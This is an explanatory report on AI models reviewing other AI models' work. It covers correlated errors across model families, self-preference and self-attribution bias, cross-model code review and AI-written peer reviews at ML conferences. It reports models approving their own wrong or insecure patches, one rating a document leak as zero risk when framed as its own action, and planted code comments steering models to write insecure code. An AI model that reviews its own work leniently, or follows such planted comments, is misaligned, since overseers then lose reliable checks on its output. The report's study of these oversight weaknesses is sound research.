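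Some faults may be invisible to a whole family of models. If a family never detects 10 percent of the producer's faults, at least 10 percent will pass no matter how many reviewers use it. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and lists things that could lower this minimum, including new sources of evidence, human expertise and formal checks.

### The effective number of judges

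A common way to summarise overlapping errors is to ask how many fully independent judges would carry the same information. For k judges the answer is

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Arbuzov (2026) explains in *Decision System Engineering* that this follows from the arithmetic of averages. Suppose k judges score the same report, their errors are equally large, and the errors of any two correlate at ρ. The variance of the average score, which measures how much it tends to stray, is (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) / k times the variance for a single judge. With n independent judges, it would be 1/n times the variance for a single judge. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives the formula.

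Three reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0 count as three independent reviewers. At a correlation of 0.3 they count as about 1.9, and at a correlation of 1 they count as one. Adding more correlated reviewers soon helps very little, because the effective number can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation. At a correlation of 0.3, even a thousand reviewers count as only about 3.3 independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula for the effective number to a panel of nine models and found that they counted as about two independent judges.

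Large panels can also look more reliable than they are. Arbuzov considers twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9. Averaging their scores gives a steadier result because it removes most of the random variation, but it reduces their bias only as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would.

The effective number describes averages, so it can mislead when any reviewer can stop a report. It also ignores how accurate the reviewers are. If one of the three managers delegates to the careless model, the effective number is still 3, but the share of faults that pass rises from 2.7 to 6.3 percent.

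Chen proves in general that, with three or more reviewers, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all the reviewers fail together. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of fault. On one panel, all three reviewers miss the first kind, and a different reviewer misses each of the other three. On another panel, everyone catches the first kind, and a different pair of reviewers misses each of the other three. On both panels, every reviewer misses half of all faults, and any two reviewers both miss a quarter. The correlation between any two reviewers is therefore 0, and the effective number of reviewers is 3, on both panels. But the first panel misses a quarter of all faults, while the second misses none.

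Chen found that all 67 models tested failed on the same 5.2 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems, about 2.5 times the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from their pairwise correlations. The estimate is rough because it rests on 17 problems.

### When delegating catches more

Independence is worth little in a reviewer who barely reads. For a single reviewer, delegation catches more faults exactly when the model passes a smaller share of the producer's errors than the human would. If the human's errors are independent of the producer's and the human's miss rate is h, the condition is

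FA < p₁ × h

where FA is the false agreement between producer and model. In the example with miss rates of 10 and 5 percent, a human who misses 30 percent of faults would pass 30 of the producer's 100 errors. The model passes about 25 at a correlation of 0.3, so it is the better reviewer, and it remains so up to a correlation of about 0.38. Near the ceiling it passes 50 and the human is better. A more careful human who misses only 20 percent would beat the model at a correlation of 0.3.

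When several reviewers delegate to the same model, it must be much more accurate than each of them for the panel to catch more faults. If j reviewers delegate, the model's single verdict replaces j independent human ones, so its miss rate must be below h^j. For three managers who each miss 30 percent of faults, the model must miss less than 30 percent if one delegates, less than 9 percent if two do, and less than 2.7 percent if all three do. A model that misses 10 percent would cut the share of faults that pass from 2.7 to 0.9 percent if one manager used it, but raise it to 10 percent if all three did, even though each would be right to believe that the model misses fewer faults than they do.

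These comparisons assume that the managers' errors are independent of one another and of the model's. If the managers' own errors overlap, the model can outperform them more easily. Kohli estimates that human panels are more independent than panels of models, but well short of fully independent.

Miss rates also leave out false alarms, so a reviewer who rejects everything has a miss rate of zero. In one of Han's invented examples, half of the items are sound, and a reviewer passes on average 67 percent of the sound items and 30 percent of the faulty ones. Among items that every reviewer passes, the share that are sound peaks at 79 percent with five reviewers and falls to 62 percent with twenty. By then very few sound items get past every reviewer, while there are still some faults that nearly every reviewer misses.

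Finally, the formulas count every fault equally. A model that misses fewer faults than the credit manager may still be the worse reviewer if the manager misses typing errors and the model misses 10 million euros of debt.

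## How similar the errors of AI models are, and how leniently they judge their own work

Researchers have measured the error correlation for many pairs of models, and it is usually well above zero, even between models from rival developers. A model may also judge its own work more leniently than other work. The two problems need different precautions, because starting a new conversation can remove some of the leniency but won't prevent errors the model would make again.

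### Wrong in the same way

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards that record each model's answers to multiple-choice questions, Stanford's Helm (71 models) and Hugging Face's leaderboard (349 models). For each pair of models, the researchers looked at the questions both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong option. They left out correct answers because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right.

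On Helm, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would coincide 33 percent of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. But some wrong answers, such as the supplier's 4 million euros, are more tempting than others, so even two models with nothing in common would probably agree more often than chance.

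After the researchers adjusted for accuracy and other characteristics, two models from the same developer shared a wrong answer more often than models from different developers, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 points on Helm. A shared base architecture added another 7.6 points on Hugging Face. Overlap also increased with accuracy. On Helm, a model whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average shared about 5.5 points more of its wrong answers with a typical partner, and the overlap rose further when both models were accurate. More accurate models therefore make fewer errors, but another accurate model is more likely to repeat them.

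Models from different companies can make almost the same errors. In the Helm data, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the models. If the credit manager had taken a draft from one of these models to the other, the second opinion would have been nearly identical to the first.

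Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer, because it marked every shared error as correct. It also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were wrong. A manager who relies on a weaker model to review a stronger one's report could therefore replace correct figures with wrong ones.

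*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of how similar two models are, adjusted for their accuracy. It takes how often the models give the same answer, subtracts how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would do so, and divides the result by the largest possible excess. A score of 0 means the models are no more alike than unrelated ones, and 1 means they always agree.

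Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of four-option questions correctly. Unrelated models would agree on about 81.3 percent of the questions, because both would be right on 81 percent and give the same wrong answer on another 0.3 percent. If the two models actually agree on 90 percent, they exceed chance agreement by 8.7 points. Dividing that by the largest possible excess, 18.7 points, gives a similarity of about 0.46. The full measure, called CAPA, also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that split 51 to 49 and 49 to 51 between two options count as nearly alike, although their top choices differ.

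The team had nine models grade, without an answer key, 39 models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. For example, one version of Alibaba's Qwen marked 71 percent of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67 percent of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama had got 51 percent right and the smaller Qwen model 41 percent.

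Judges might have given higher marks to models similar to themselves because those models were more accurate, so Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. The remaining correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. Shared errors could produce this correlation even without a preference for familiar answers, because a judge that has learned the same false fact as the producer will mark it correct. The researchers also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. They tested judges from 2024, so the findings may not hold for later models.

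### Panels of newer models

Kohli's panel of nine models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted as only about 2.2 independent judges. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 items, Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. On the 319 items where all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9 percent of the time.

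The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of items, about the same as the best single model's 71.8 percent. A simulation of judges with the same individual error patterns but independent votes reached about 94 percent. Kohli tried more complex ways of combining votes, some of which used the correct answers, but they closed at most 11 percent of that gap. On two similar datasets, the best single model beat the panel. The effective number for the human annotators was between 4.0 and 5.8, depending on the dataset.

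Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested panels of AI judges that were asked to pick the better of two answers. Their main panel had ten judges, made by giving each of five small open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) two prompts. They also tested leading commercial models.

| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
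| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading and five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three leading models, from different developers, chose the better answer 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they shared errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The correlation among leading models from different developers (0.42) was about the same as among three Gemini models (0.40).

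Part of this overlap could come from items that are hard for all models. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the average correlation between leading models barely changed on one dataset (0.465 to 0.467) and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. But they measured difficulty by how the small models performed, which may not capture what is hard for much stronger ones. Mistakes in the answer key are another possible cause, since two accurate models would both appear to err wherever the key is wrong. Random mistakes in the key made little difference for the small models. They could matter more for models that are right 92 percent of the time, because a few bad labels would account for a large share of those models' apparent errors.

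If these figures are about right, two leading models that each err on 8 percent of items, with a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, share about 60 percent of their errors. A review by a rival company's best model would then catch only about two fifths of the mistakes made by the model that produced the work.

The small models' errors were much more independent of the leading models' errors, with a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were wrong on about a third of items. By the same formula, a small model would expose about 55 percent of a leading model's errors, more than a rival leading model would. It would also object to about a third of the correct answers, so roughly seven out of eight of its objections would be mistaken, and a busy credit manager would soon stop reading them. In majority votes, the three leading models were right on 93.3 percent of items, compared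 with 91.5 percent for the mixed panel of eleven, even though the mixed panel had a much higher effective number of judges.

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families reduces false agreement, using 15 open-weight models from five families. Their main comparison used linear probes rather than the models' written answers. These probes are simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

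With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models within a family and 0.26 for pairs across families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 percent of false claims within families to 8.9 percent across them. With another type of probe, the correlation was also lower across families (0.35, compared with 0.42 within them), but false agreement was slightly higher, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent.

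The gain from mixing model families was small because correlation accounted for only about half of the false agreement. The rest was chance overlap, which mixing families doesn't reduce. False agreement also ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across individual pairs of models, so which two models were paired mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

Two of the five families had only one model each, so those models appeared only in cross-family pairs. They were less accurate than average, which made mixing families look worse than it was. Without them, false agreement across families was 8.9 percent with the first type of probe and 8.4 percent with the second, so mixing lowered it by at most one percentage point. The experiment had models judge fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may overlap more when one model judges text that another generated.

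### Two kinds of leniency

Shared errors can lead a model to miss a fault even when it favours no one. Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own text, or text like it, above comparable text from elsewhere. Researchers look for it by comparing a model's ratings of texts from different models, usually with the names hidden. Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate the same item more favourably when the conversation implies that the model produced it. To find this bias, researchers keep the text fixed and change only how the conversation presents it.

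When the credit manager pastes the supplier report into a new session, self-preference can still affect the model's answer, but nothing in the conversation implies that the model wrote the report. If the manager asks in the original conversation, both self-preference and the model's apparent authorship can bias the check.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models favoured their own answers when judging medical advice. Eight models from four developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to a medical search service. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written each one.

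A good model may deserve to rank itself highly, so the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. Models placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher on average. All eight did so, including those whose answers the other judges ranked near the bottom. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer reduced the effect slightly, by 0.09 positions. When the models judged simulated consultations with patients, the effect was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions.

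No physicians ranked the answers, so the experiment can't show whose ranking was right. A model that rates a certain drug as the best choice will recommend it and also rank that recommendation highly. This judgement is consistent, but it may be right or wrong. If it is wrong, it undermines a two-party check, because the same error that shaped the draft will lead the model to favour it during review.

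In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison. They gave ten models a list of 200 one-sentence ingredients for a story, such as events and characters, and asked each to choose the 20 most useful. The models then rated one another's selections on a seven-point scale, with no names attached. No model wrote a story, so there was no wording to recognise, but a simple classifier still identified which model had made a selection 50.7 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance.

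Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average ratings. But Kimi K2.6, which had the largest gap, also received some of the highest ratings from nearly every other judge. The advantage disappeared once Chae and colleagues controlled for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge. This result depended partly on excluding two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores. With them included, an advantage of 0.18 points remained, but it was not significant in a further test that let the effect vary between judges.

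Other researchers have also questioned how much self-preference is real. According to Chae and colleagues, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes almost 90 percent of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in telling good answers from bad ones on hard questions. A model that fails on a hard question will often judge answers to it poorly, including its own, and these mistakes can look like favouritism. By contrast, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in which judges apply a list of specific criteria, reports that controlling for the capability of the model that wrote the answer weakened the effect in some cases but never removed it. Having the judges reason for longer didn't reduce it.

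Much of this dispute is about preferences, such as which of several acceptable answers a model rates highest. The narrower question for a reviewer is whether a model accepts its own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this for six small open-weight models that answer questions about medical images. Each model checked its answers in a fresh context, and on average the models accepted 71.0 percent of their own wrong answers.

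The researchers then had every model judge wrong answers from all six, with the source hidden. All six favoured their own errors, even after the researchers adjusted for some models accepting nearly everything and some producing errors that would fool any judge. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had produced it. At those ratios, a model that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept between 70 and 90 percent of its own comparable errors.

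When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79.0 percent of the time, so these models weren't simply being swayed by the sight of a familiar answer. Likewise, a manager who asks a new session to work out the supplier's total debt from the accounts, without showing it the draft, may get 4 million euros again.

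It helped to ask the model a narrower question. The researchers had it identify one visible detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, then report that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9 percent of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also overturned 12.1 percent of the correct ones. For the supplier report, the equivalent question would be what the accounts list as borrowings due after more than a year. Models this small are much weaker than those most organisations use, so the exact rates may not carry over.

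### Asking in the conversation that produced the work

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one experiment, the models wrote patches, which are small changes to a program's code, to fix problems in real software. The software's own tests then showed which patches worked. The researchers asked for a rating of how likely each patch was to be correct, and varied where the request appeared:

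- **New conversation:** the user pastes in the patch and asks for a rating.
- **Follow-up question:** the patch appears as the model's own previous message, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Same reply:** the model writes the patch and rates it in one message.

They used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

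The score was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when it did so in answer to a follow-up question and 0.89 when it did so in the same reply. This means it put about 1, 8 and 11 in 100 such pairs in the wrong order, respectively. The score fell mainly because ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones.

Some individual shifts were much larger. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when the conversation presented the leak as its own action. In another experiment, comments planted in the code led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation implied that the model had written it. Giving models more room to reason didn't consistently help.

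The bias was strongest when the model had written the patch itself, so the layout of the conversation was not the whole cause. When the researchers placed another model's patch where the judge's own earlier message would normally stand, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. An AI reviewer may therefore do well when a company tests it on a fixed set of code from elsewhere, then be too lenient with its own work.

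Khullar and colleagues found that just telling the model who had written the patch had little effect. In a new conversation, a model's average ratings typically stayed within 0.5 points out of 10 whether the prompt named that model as the author, named another model or said nothing. Chae and colleagues found a clearer effect. All ten of their judges gave higher scores to a selection labelled "your own selection" than to one labelled as another model's, whoever had actually made it. But the average difference was only about 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 7, not far from the upper end of what Khullar and colleagues saw. The selections were also a matter of taste, with no tests to establish the right answer.

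Models can also be more easily persuaded by an argument when told it is their own. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models changed their answers an average of 7.1 percentage points more often when the prompt attributed a counterargument to their own earlier session than when the same argument was anonymous. This effect may be fading, as *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reports that older models often stuck to a moral judgement they didn't otherwise favour when the prompt presented it as their own past view, while newer models did so much less.

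Whether a reviewer checks a report in the same conversation or a new one makes a large practical difference. A manager who types "Are you sure this is right?" under the finished supplier report is using the kind of check most exposed to self-attribution bias. Pasting the report into a new conversation avoids this, a fix that Khullar and colleagues describe as relatively easy. Calling it "this report" instead of "your report" matters much less, though the neutral wording takes no extra effort.

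This seems to conflict with Song's finding that a fresh session improved error detection by only 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant. A likely explanation is that a new session helps only if the model can recognise the error when it sees the work afresh, and the two tasks differed in this respect. In the coding experiment, the model could tell working patches from failing ones almost perfectly when it saw them afresh, so the bias was masking an ability it had. In Song's experiment, the model found only about a quarter of the planted errors even in a fresh session.

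Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks and note that the bias may differ in long projects with many steps. The most recent model they tested was GPT-5, and newer models have since replaced the ones in their study.

### Whether a different model helps

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* gives the broadest comparison. In it, 37 open-weight models solved problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, and 21 of them also checked solutions. The gain from checking is the accuracy of the solutions that pass minus the accuracy of all solutions. If 60 percent of a model's solutions are right, and 75 percent of those that pass are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

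Checks by a model from another family generally brought the largest gains, and self-checks the smallest. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families.

The newer models may gain little from checking their own answers because they already check as they work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of the solutions from Qwen3 and 73 percent of those from DeepSeek, compared with 1 or 2 percent for two older model families. If that is the reason, asking such a model whether its finished report is sound mostly repeats a check it has already made.

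Song's experiment is closer to reviewing a supplier report, because the reviewers had to find errors in finished work. One review by the producing model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent of the planted errors, while two reviews by the producing model found 42.7 percent. Of the 85 errors that at least one of the two models found, both found only 35.

The mixed pair's lead over two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, was too small to show whether the pair did well because its models differed or because they were capable. On the items where all the reviews succeeded, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference of 4.1 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, −2.1 to 10.3).

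The results varied with the kind of work. On code, a fresh review by the producing model had an F1 score of 40.7 percent, while GPT-5.4 scored up to 37.2 percent. On tutorials, which are closer to a supplier report, the producing model scored 24.5 percent at best, while every arrangement with an outside model scored at least 30.1 percent. Those outside models included Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model that did no better than the producing model overall. This suggests a different model can help with documents even when it isn't stronger, but Song didn't test the difference for statistical significance.

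The language of the reviews may also explain the result. All the material was in Korean, and an automatic matcher compared the reviewers' findings with Korean descriptions of the planted errors. In one run, 20 of the 30 fresh reviews by the producing model were in English, while the other reviews were mostly in Korean. The matcher may therefore have missed some errors that the producing model had found, and nobody checked the matches by hand. The headline figures also come from one of the more favourable runs. Across runs, mixed pairs found 44.7 to 56.7 percent of the errors, and two reviews by the producing model found 30.0 to 42.7 percent.

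Outside models also introduce mistakes. Song attributed about 9 percent of their false alarms to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer flagged a tool or feature as nonexistent when the producing model had described it correctly.

Song's experiment used Claude Opus 4.6 as the producer and GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models as outside reviewers. Newer versions have since replaced all of these models. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a related test with the later Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*. Each model wrote programs for 116 competition problems. A reviewer then read the problem and the draft, without running the code, and produced a final version. The table gives the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

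| Who wrote the program | No review | Reviewed by the same model | Reviewed by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

Using a different model as the reviewer does not by itself make a review useful. Claude's review improved GPT-5.5's programs, but GPT-5.5's review made Claude's worse, repairing 3 failing programs and breaking 13 working ones. Same-model review can still be quite useful. When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own programs, they improved about 70 percent as much as they did when Claude reviewed them. Claude's review of GPT-5.5's programs produced no better results than having Claude write the programs in the first place.

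The reviewer in this test replaced the draft, whereas a human can reject a bad suggestion. But if a manager accepts a model's changes without reading the accounts, a weaker reviewing model can make the report worse.

Comparing reviewers fairly is also difficult because strong models make errors that are harder to spot. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well models find mistakes in solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were both worst at catching errors in Gemini's solutions, so at least part of Gemini's trouble with its own work came from the subtlety of the errors rather than leniency. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker reviewer, couldn't identify the errors in the stronger models' solutions even though it came from a different developer.

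The best outside reviewer also depends on the kind of error. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested how well judges resisted misleading cues, such as an appeal to a false authority. When another Qwen model audited a Qwen model's judgement, accuracy under the false-authority cue rose from 66.5 to 74.0 percent. An auditor from a different model family did better on three of the four kinds of cue, but no single auditor was best for all four.

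To tell whether a reviewer catches errors because it differs from the producer or because it is more capable, researchers need every model to review every other model's work, and must then adjust for how strict each reviewer is and how subtle each producer's errors are. Jin and colleagues did this and found that models missed their own errors more often than their general strictness could explain. Their evidence comes from small models and medical images. Song proposes a similar design that would vary the producer, the reviewer and the conversation separately, using established tests of factual claims and legal documents.

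## AI-written reviews in scientific peer review

Scientific peer review offers the largest public record of how reviewers use models. Researchers send a paper to a journal or conference, others in the field assess it, and an editor or senior colleague decides whether to accept it. ICLR keeps the reviews online even for papers it rejects, so anyone can search tens of thousands of reviews for signs of AI writing and compare the flagged ones with human reviews of the same papers.

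### How common AI-written reviews are

Estimates of AI use range from about a fifth of reviews to more than half of reviewers, largely because they count different things. In a 2025 survey by the publisher Frontiers, more than half of the researchers said they had used AI in peer review. That would include reviewers who only had a model correct their grammar, so the survey doesn't show how many verdicts came from a model.

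Other estimates are based on the text of the reviews. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, compared the vocabulary of each review with typical human and AI writing. They called a review AI-assisted if they estimated that more than 15 percent of it came from a model. By that standard, 26.65 percent of the reviews for ICLR 2025 were AI-assisted, almost double the share a year earlier. The share was 3.31 percent for papers and about 49 percent for metareviews, in which an area chair (a senior researcher who oversees a paper's reviews) sums up the reviews and recommends a decision. The method can't distinguish a model's opinion from a person's opinion in a model's words. It may also miss text from some models, because its samples of AI writing came only from OpenAI models.

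Classifiers can look for reviews written entirely by a model. The ICLR 2026 estimate that Naito cites comes from *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025), published by Pangram, a company that sells AI detection. Its classifier rated 15,899 reviews, or 21 percent, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. As a check, Emi ran the classifier on reviews from ICLR 2022, which predate ChatGPT, and it rated none as fully AI-generated. Some of the 15,899 may still contain a human judgement, since a reviewer can read a paper, jot down objections and have a model write them up. ICLR (2026) also described running two detectors on all its reviews but did not give the share they flagged.

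These measures can be compared at one conference, ICML 2026. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, surveyed 1,311 of its reviewers anonymously and ran Pangram's classifier on a sample of reviews. Of the reviewers under the ban on LLMs, 22.5 percent admitted using one. But the classifier rated 52.2 percent of the reviews for papers under the ban as human-written, and the rest as AI-generated or mixed. The conference's own enforcement, which could detect only some kinds of violation, flagged about 1.5 percent.

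The survey probably understates use under the ban. Fewer than a tenth of the conference's reviewers answered, some may not have wanted to admit breaking it, and the organisers had excluded those they had already caught. The classifier may overstate use, because detectors often misclassify human reviews polished by a model as model-written.

The survey also comes closest to measuring how much reviewers delegate to models. Among reviewers under the permissive policy, which allows a model to help with understanding and wording, 36.5 percent admitted at least one banned use. About 24 percent had asked a model to brainstorm feedback or questions, 16 percent had it draft an outline or part of the review, and 15 percent had it identify strengths or weaknesses. Checking technical correctness, which the policy did not explicitly address, was also common (41 percent). One respondent may have been "influenced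 by the LLM to change the final judgment".

AI writing is also common in reviews outside machine learning. Pangram's classifier also detected some AI-generated text in nearly 40 percent of recent reviews at the management journal *Organization Science*, according to the newsletter Scalene. The fastest-growing group was reviews with between 30 and 70 percent AI text, which suggests that people and models are often writing them together.

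The pressure on reviewers has grown since Emi's count. ICLR received about 60,000 submissions for its 2027 conference, according to an October post by the computer scientist Hiemstra (2026). The previous round had 19,525 valid submissions.

### Kinder to weak papers

Sharma and colleagues wanted to know whether AI-assisted reviews favour AI-assisted papers. They collected more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. Their main analysis used ICLR 2024 and 2025, where rejected papers are public too. Reviewers there rate papers from 1 to 10, and the average ratings were:

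| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews were kinder to both kinds of paper, but the gap was 0.38 points larger for AI-assisted papers. Some research areas might have both more AI use and higher scores, so the researchers fitted this equation:

rating = baseline + a × (AI-assisted paper) + b × (AI-assisted review) + c × (both) + adjustment for research area

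Each bracket equals 1 if its description fits and 0 otherwise. An AI-assisted review therefore adds b points to a human paper's rating and b + c points to an AI-assisted paper's rating, so c measures the extra leniency toward AI-assisted papers. The estimates were b = 0.253 and c = 0.376, so differences between research areas explained almost none of the pattern.

The equation still compares different papers, which may differ in quality. Sharma and colleagues therefore took 10,945 papers with at least one human and one AI-assisted review, and subtracted the human rating from the AI-assisted rating of the same paper. AI-assisted ratings were higher by an average of 0.244 points for human papers and 0.340 points for AI-assisted papers. The extra leniency toward AI-assisted papers thus fell to 0.096 points (p = 0.058), which is weak evidence of any preference.

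The researchers attribute most of the original pattern to AI-assisted reviews being lenient towards weak papers in general. To measure quality separately, they set aside one human review of each paper and grouped the papers by that review's rating. For papers rated 3 or lower, AI-assisted reviews gave scores about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the remaining human reviews did. For higher-rated papers, the gap fell to about zero. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2 percent of the weakest group and 2.2 percent of the strongest.

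AI-assisted reviews can appear to favour AI-assisted papers when they are simply more lenient towards weak papers. Suppose, as an invented example, that they add 0.5 points to every weak paper and nothing to any other. If 60 percent of AI-assisted papers and 30 percent of human papers are weak, AI-assisted papers gain 0.3 points on average and human papers gain 0.15. The 0.15-point difference looks like favouritism, although the reviews treat equally weak papers the same way.

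This explanation fits most of the data, but a small preference is still possible. Within each quality group, Sharma and colleagues found no significant difference when they compared reviews of the same paper, but only the weakest group contained more than 66 AI-assisted papers, so they could have missed a modest effect. When they compared different papers of middling quality, they still found about half a point of extra leniency. Human reviewers may also account for some of the pattern, since they rated weak AI-assisted papers about a point lower than weak human-written ones.

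Leniency matters whether or not it favours AI writing, because a second party is there to stop weak work. Among papers that the set-aside reviewer had rated 5, just below the line for acceptance, 69.5 percent of AI-assisted reviews agreed with the conference's final decision, compared with 75.0 percent of human reviews. Of the AI-assisted reviews that disagreed, more than nine in ten had favourably rated a paper that the conference rejected.

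Emi also found that ratings rose with the amount of AI in a review and concluded that reviewers were letting AI judge the papers. Emi argues that the average rating should have stayed the same if a model had only reworded the reviewers' opinions. But people who use AI for reviews may be more lenient or less experienced to begin with. Comparing reviews of the same paper, as Sharma and colleagues did, doesn't remove that difference between reviewers.

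### What changes when the model decides alone

Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review 540 ICLR 2025 papers without a human reviewer. It gave nearly all of them a 6 or 7, whatever their quality. The researchers treated a rating above 5 as favouring acceptance, so GPT-4o would have favoured accepting almost all of them. Actual AI-assisted reviews also rated weak papers too highly, but they distinguished good papers from bad ones to some extent. The people using the models had apparently either corrected some of the leniency or formed their own view and used the model mainly to write the text.

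GPT-4o's ratings exceeded the human ones by 2.2 points for AI-assisted papers and 1.6 points for human papers. A reviewer that gives every paper about the same score will exceed human ratings most for the weakest group, and the difference between the two groups disappeared among accepted papers. The researchers avoided the newer GPT-5 because its training data might have included the original reviews. GPT-4o is now an old model, so current models may not share its inability to tell papers apart.

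Area chairs seem to have done more of the judging themselves. Papers with an AI-assisted metareview had about 1.24 times the odds of acceptance of papers with a human one, after the researchers adjusted for the reviewers' average rating, their disagreement and the research area. When GPT-4o wrote metareviews from the same reviews, it accepted only 19.1 percent of 230 papers, while the conference accepted 46.5 percent. If area chairs had copied a model like this one, AI-assisted metareviews should have been harsher than human ones. A different model or prompt could have produced different recommendations, though, so this evidence is indirect.

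Kim, Deng and colleagues assigned ICML's two policies at random to avoid comparing different kinds of reviewer. They moved 1,686 papers whose authors would have accepted the permissive policy to the ban, and compared them with 15,191 similar papers that stayed under the permissive policy. The average score, on a scale from 1 to 6, was 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 under the permissive policy. The acceptance rates were 27.0 and 26.5 percent, respectively. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7 percent longer.

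They also randomly assigned individual reviewers to the ban or the permissive policy and compared reviews of the same 940 papers. The scores were again almost identical. The policies did change behaviour, since the classifier rated 48.2 percent of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4 percent under the permissive policy. But if each of the additional AI-influenced reviews had scored a quarter of a point higher, the average would have risen by only about 0.03 points, which is within this comparison's margin of error of 0.07.

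The comparison between whole papers was more precise, so permitted AI help probably doesn't change scores much. Neither policy allowed reviewers to let a model decide their verdict, but some did so under both. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen if all of a conference's reviewers did.

### When models write both the paper and the review

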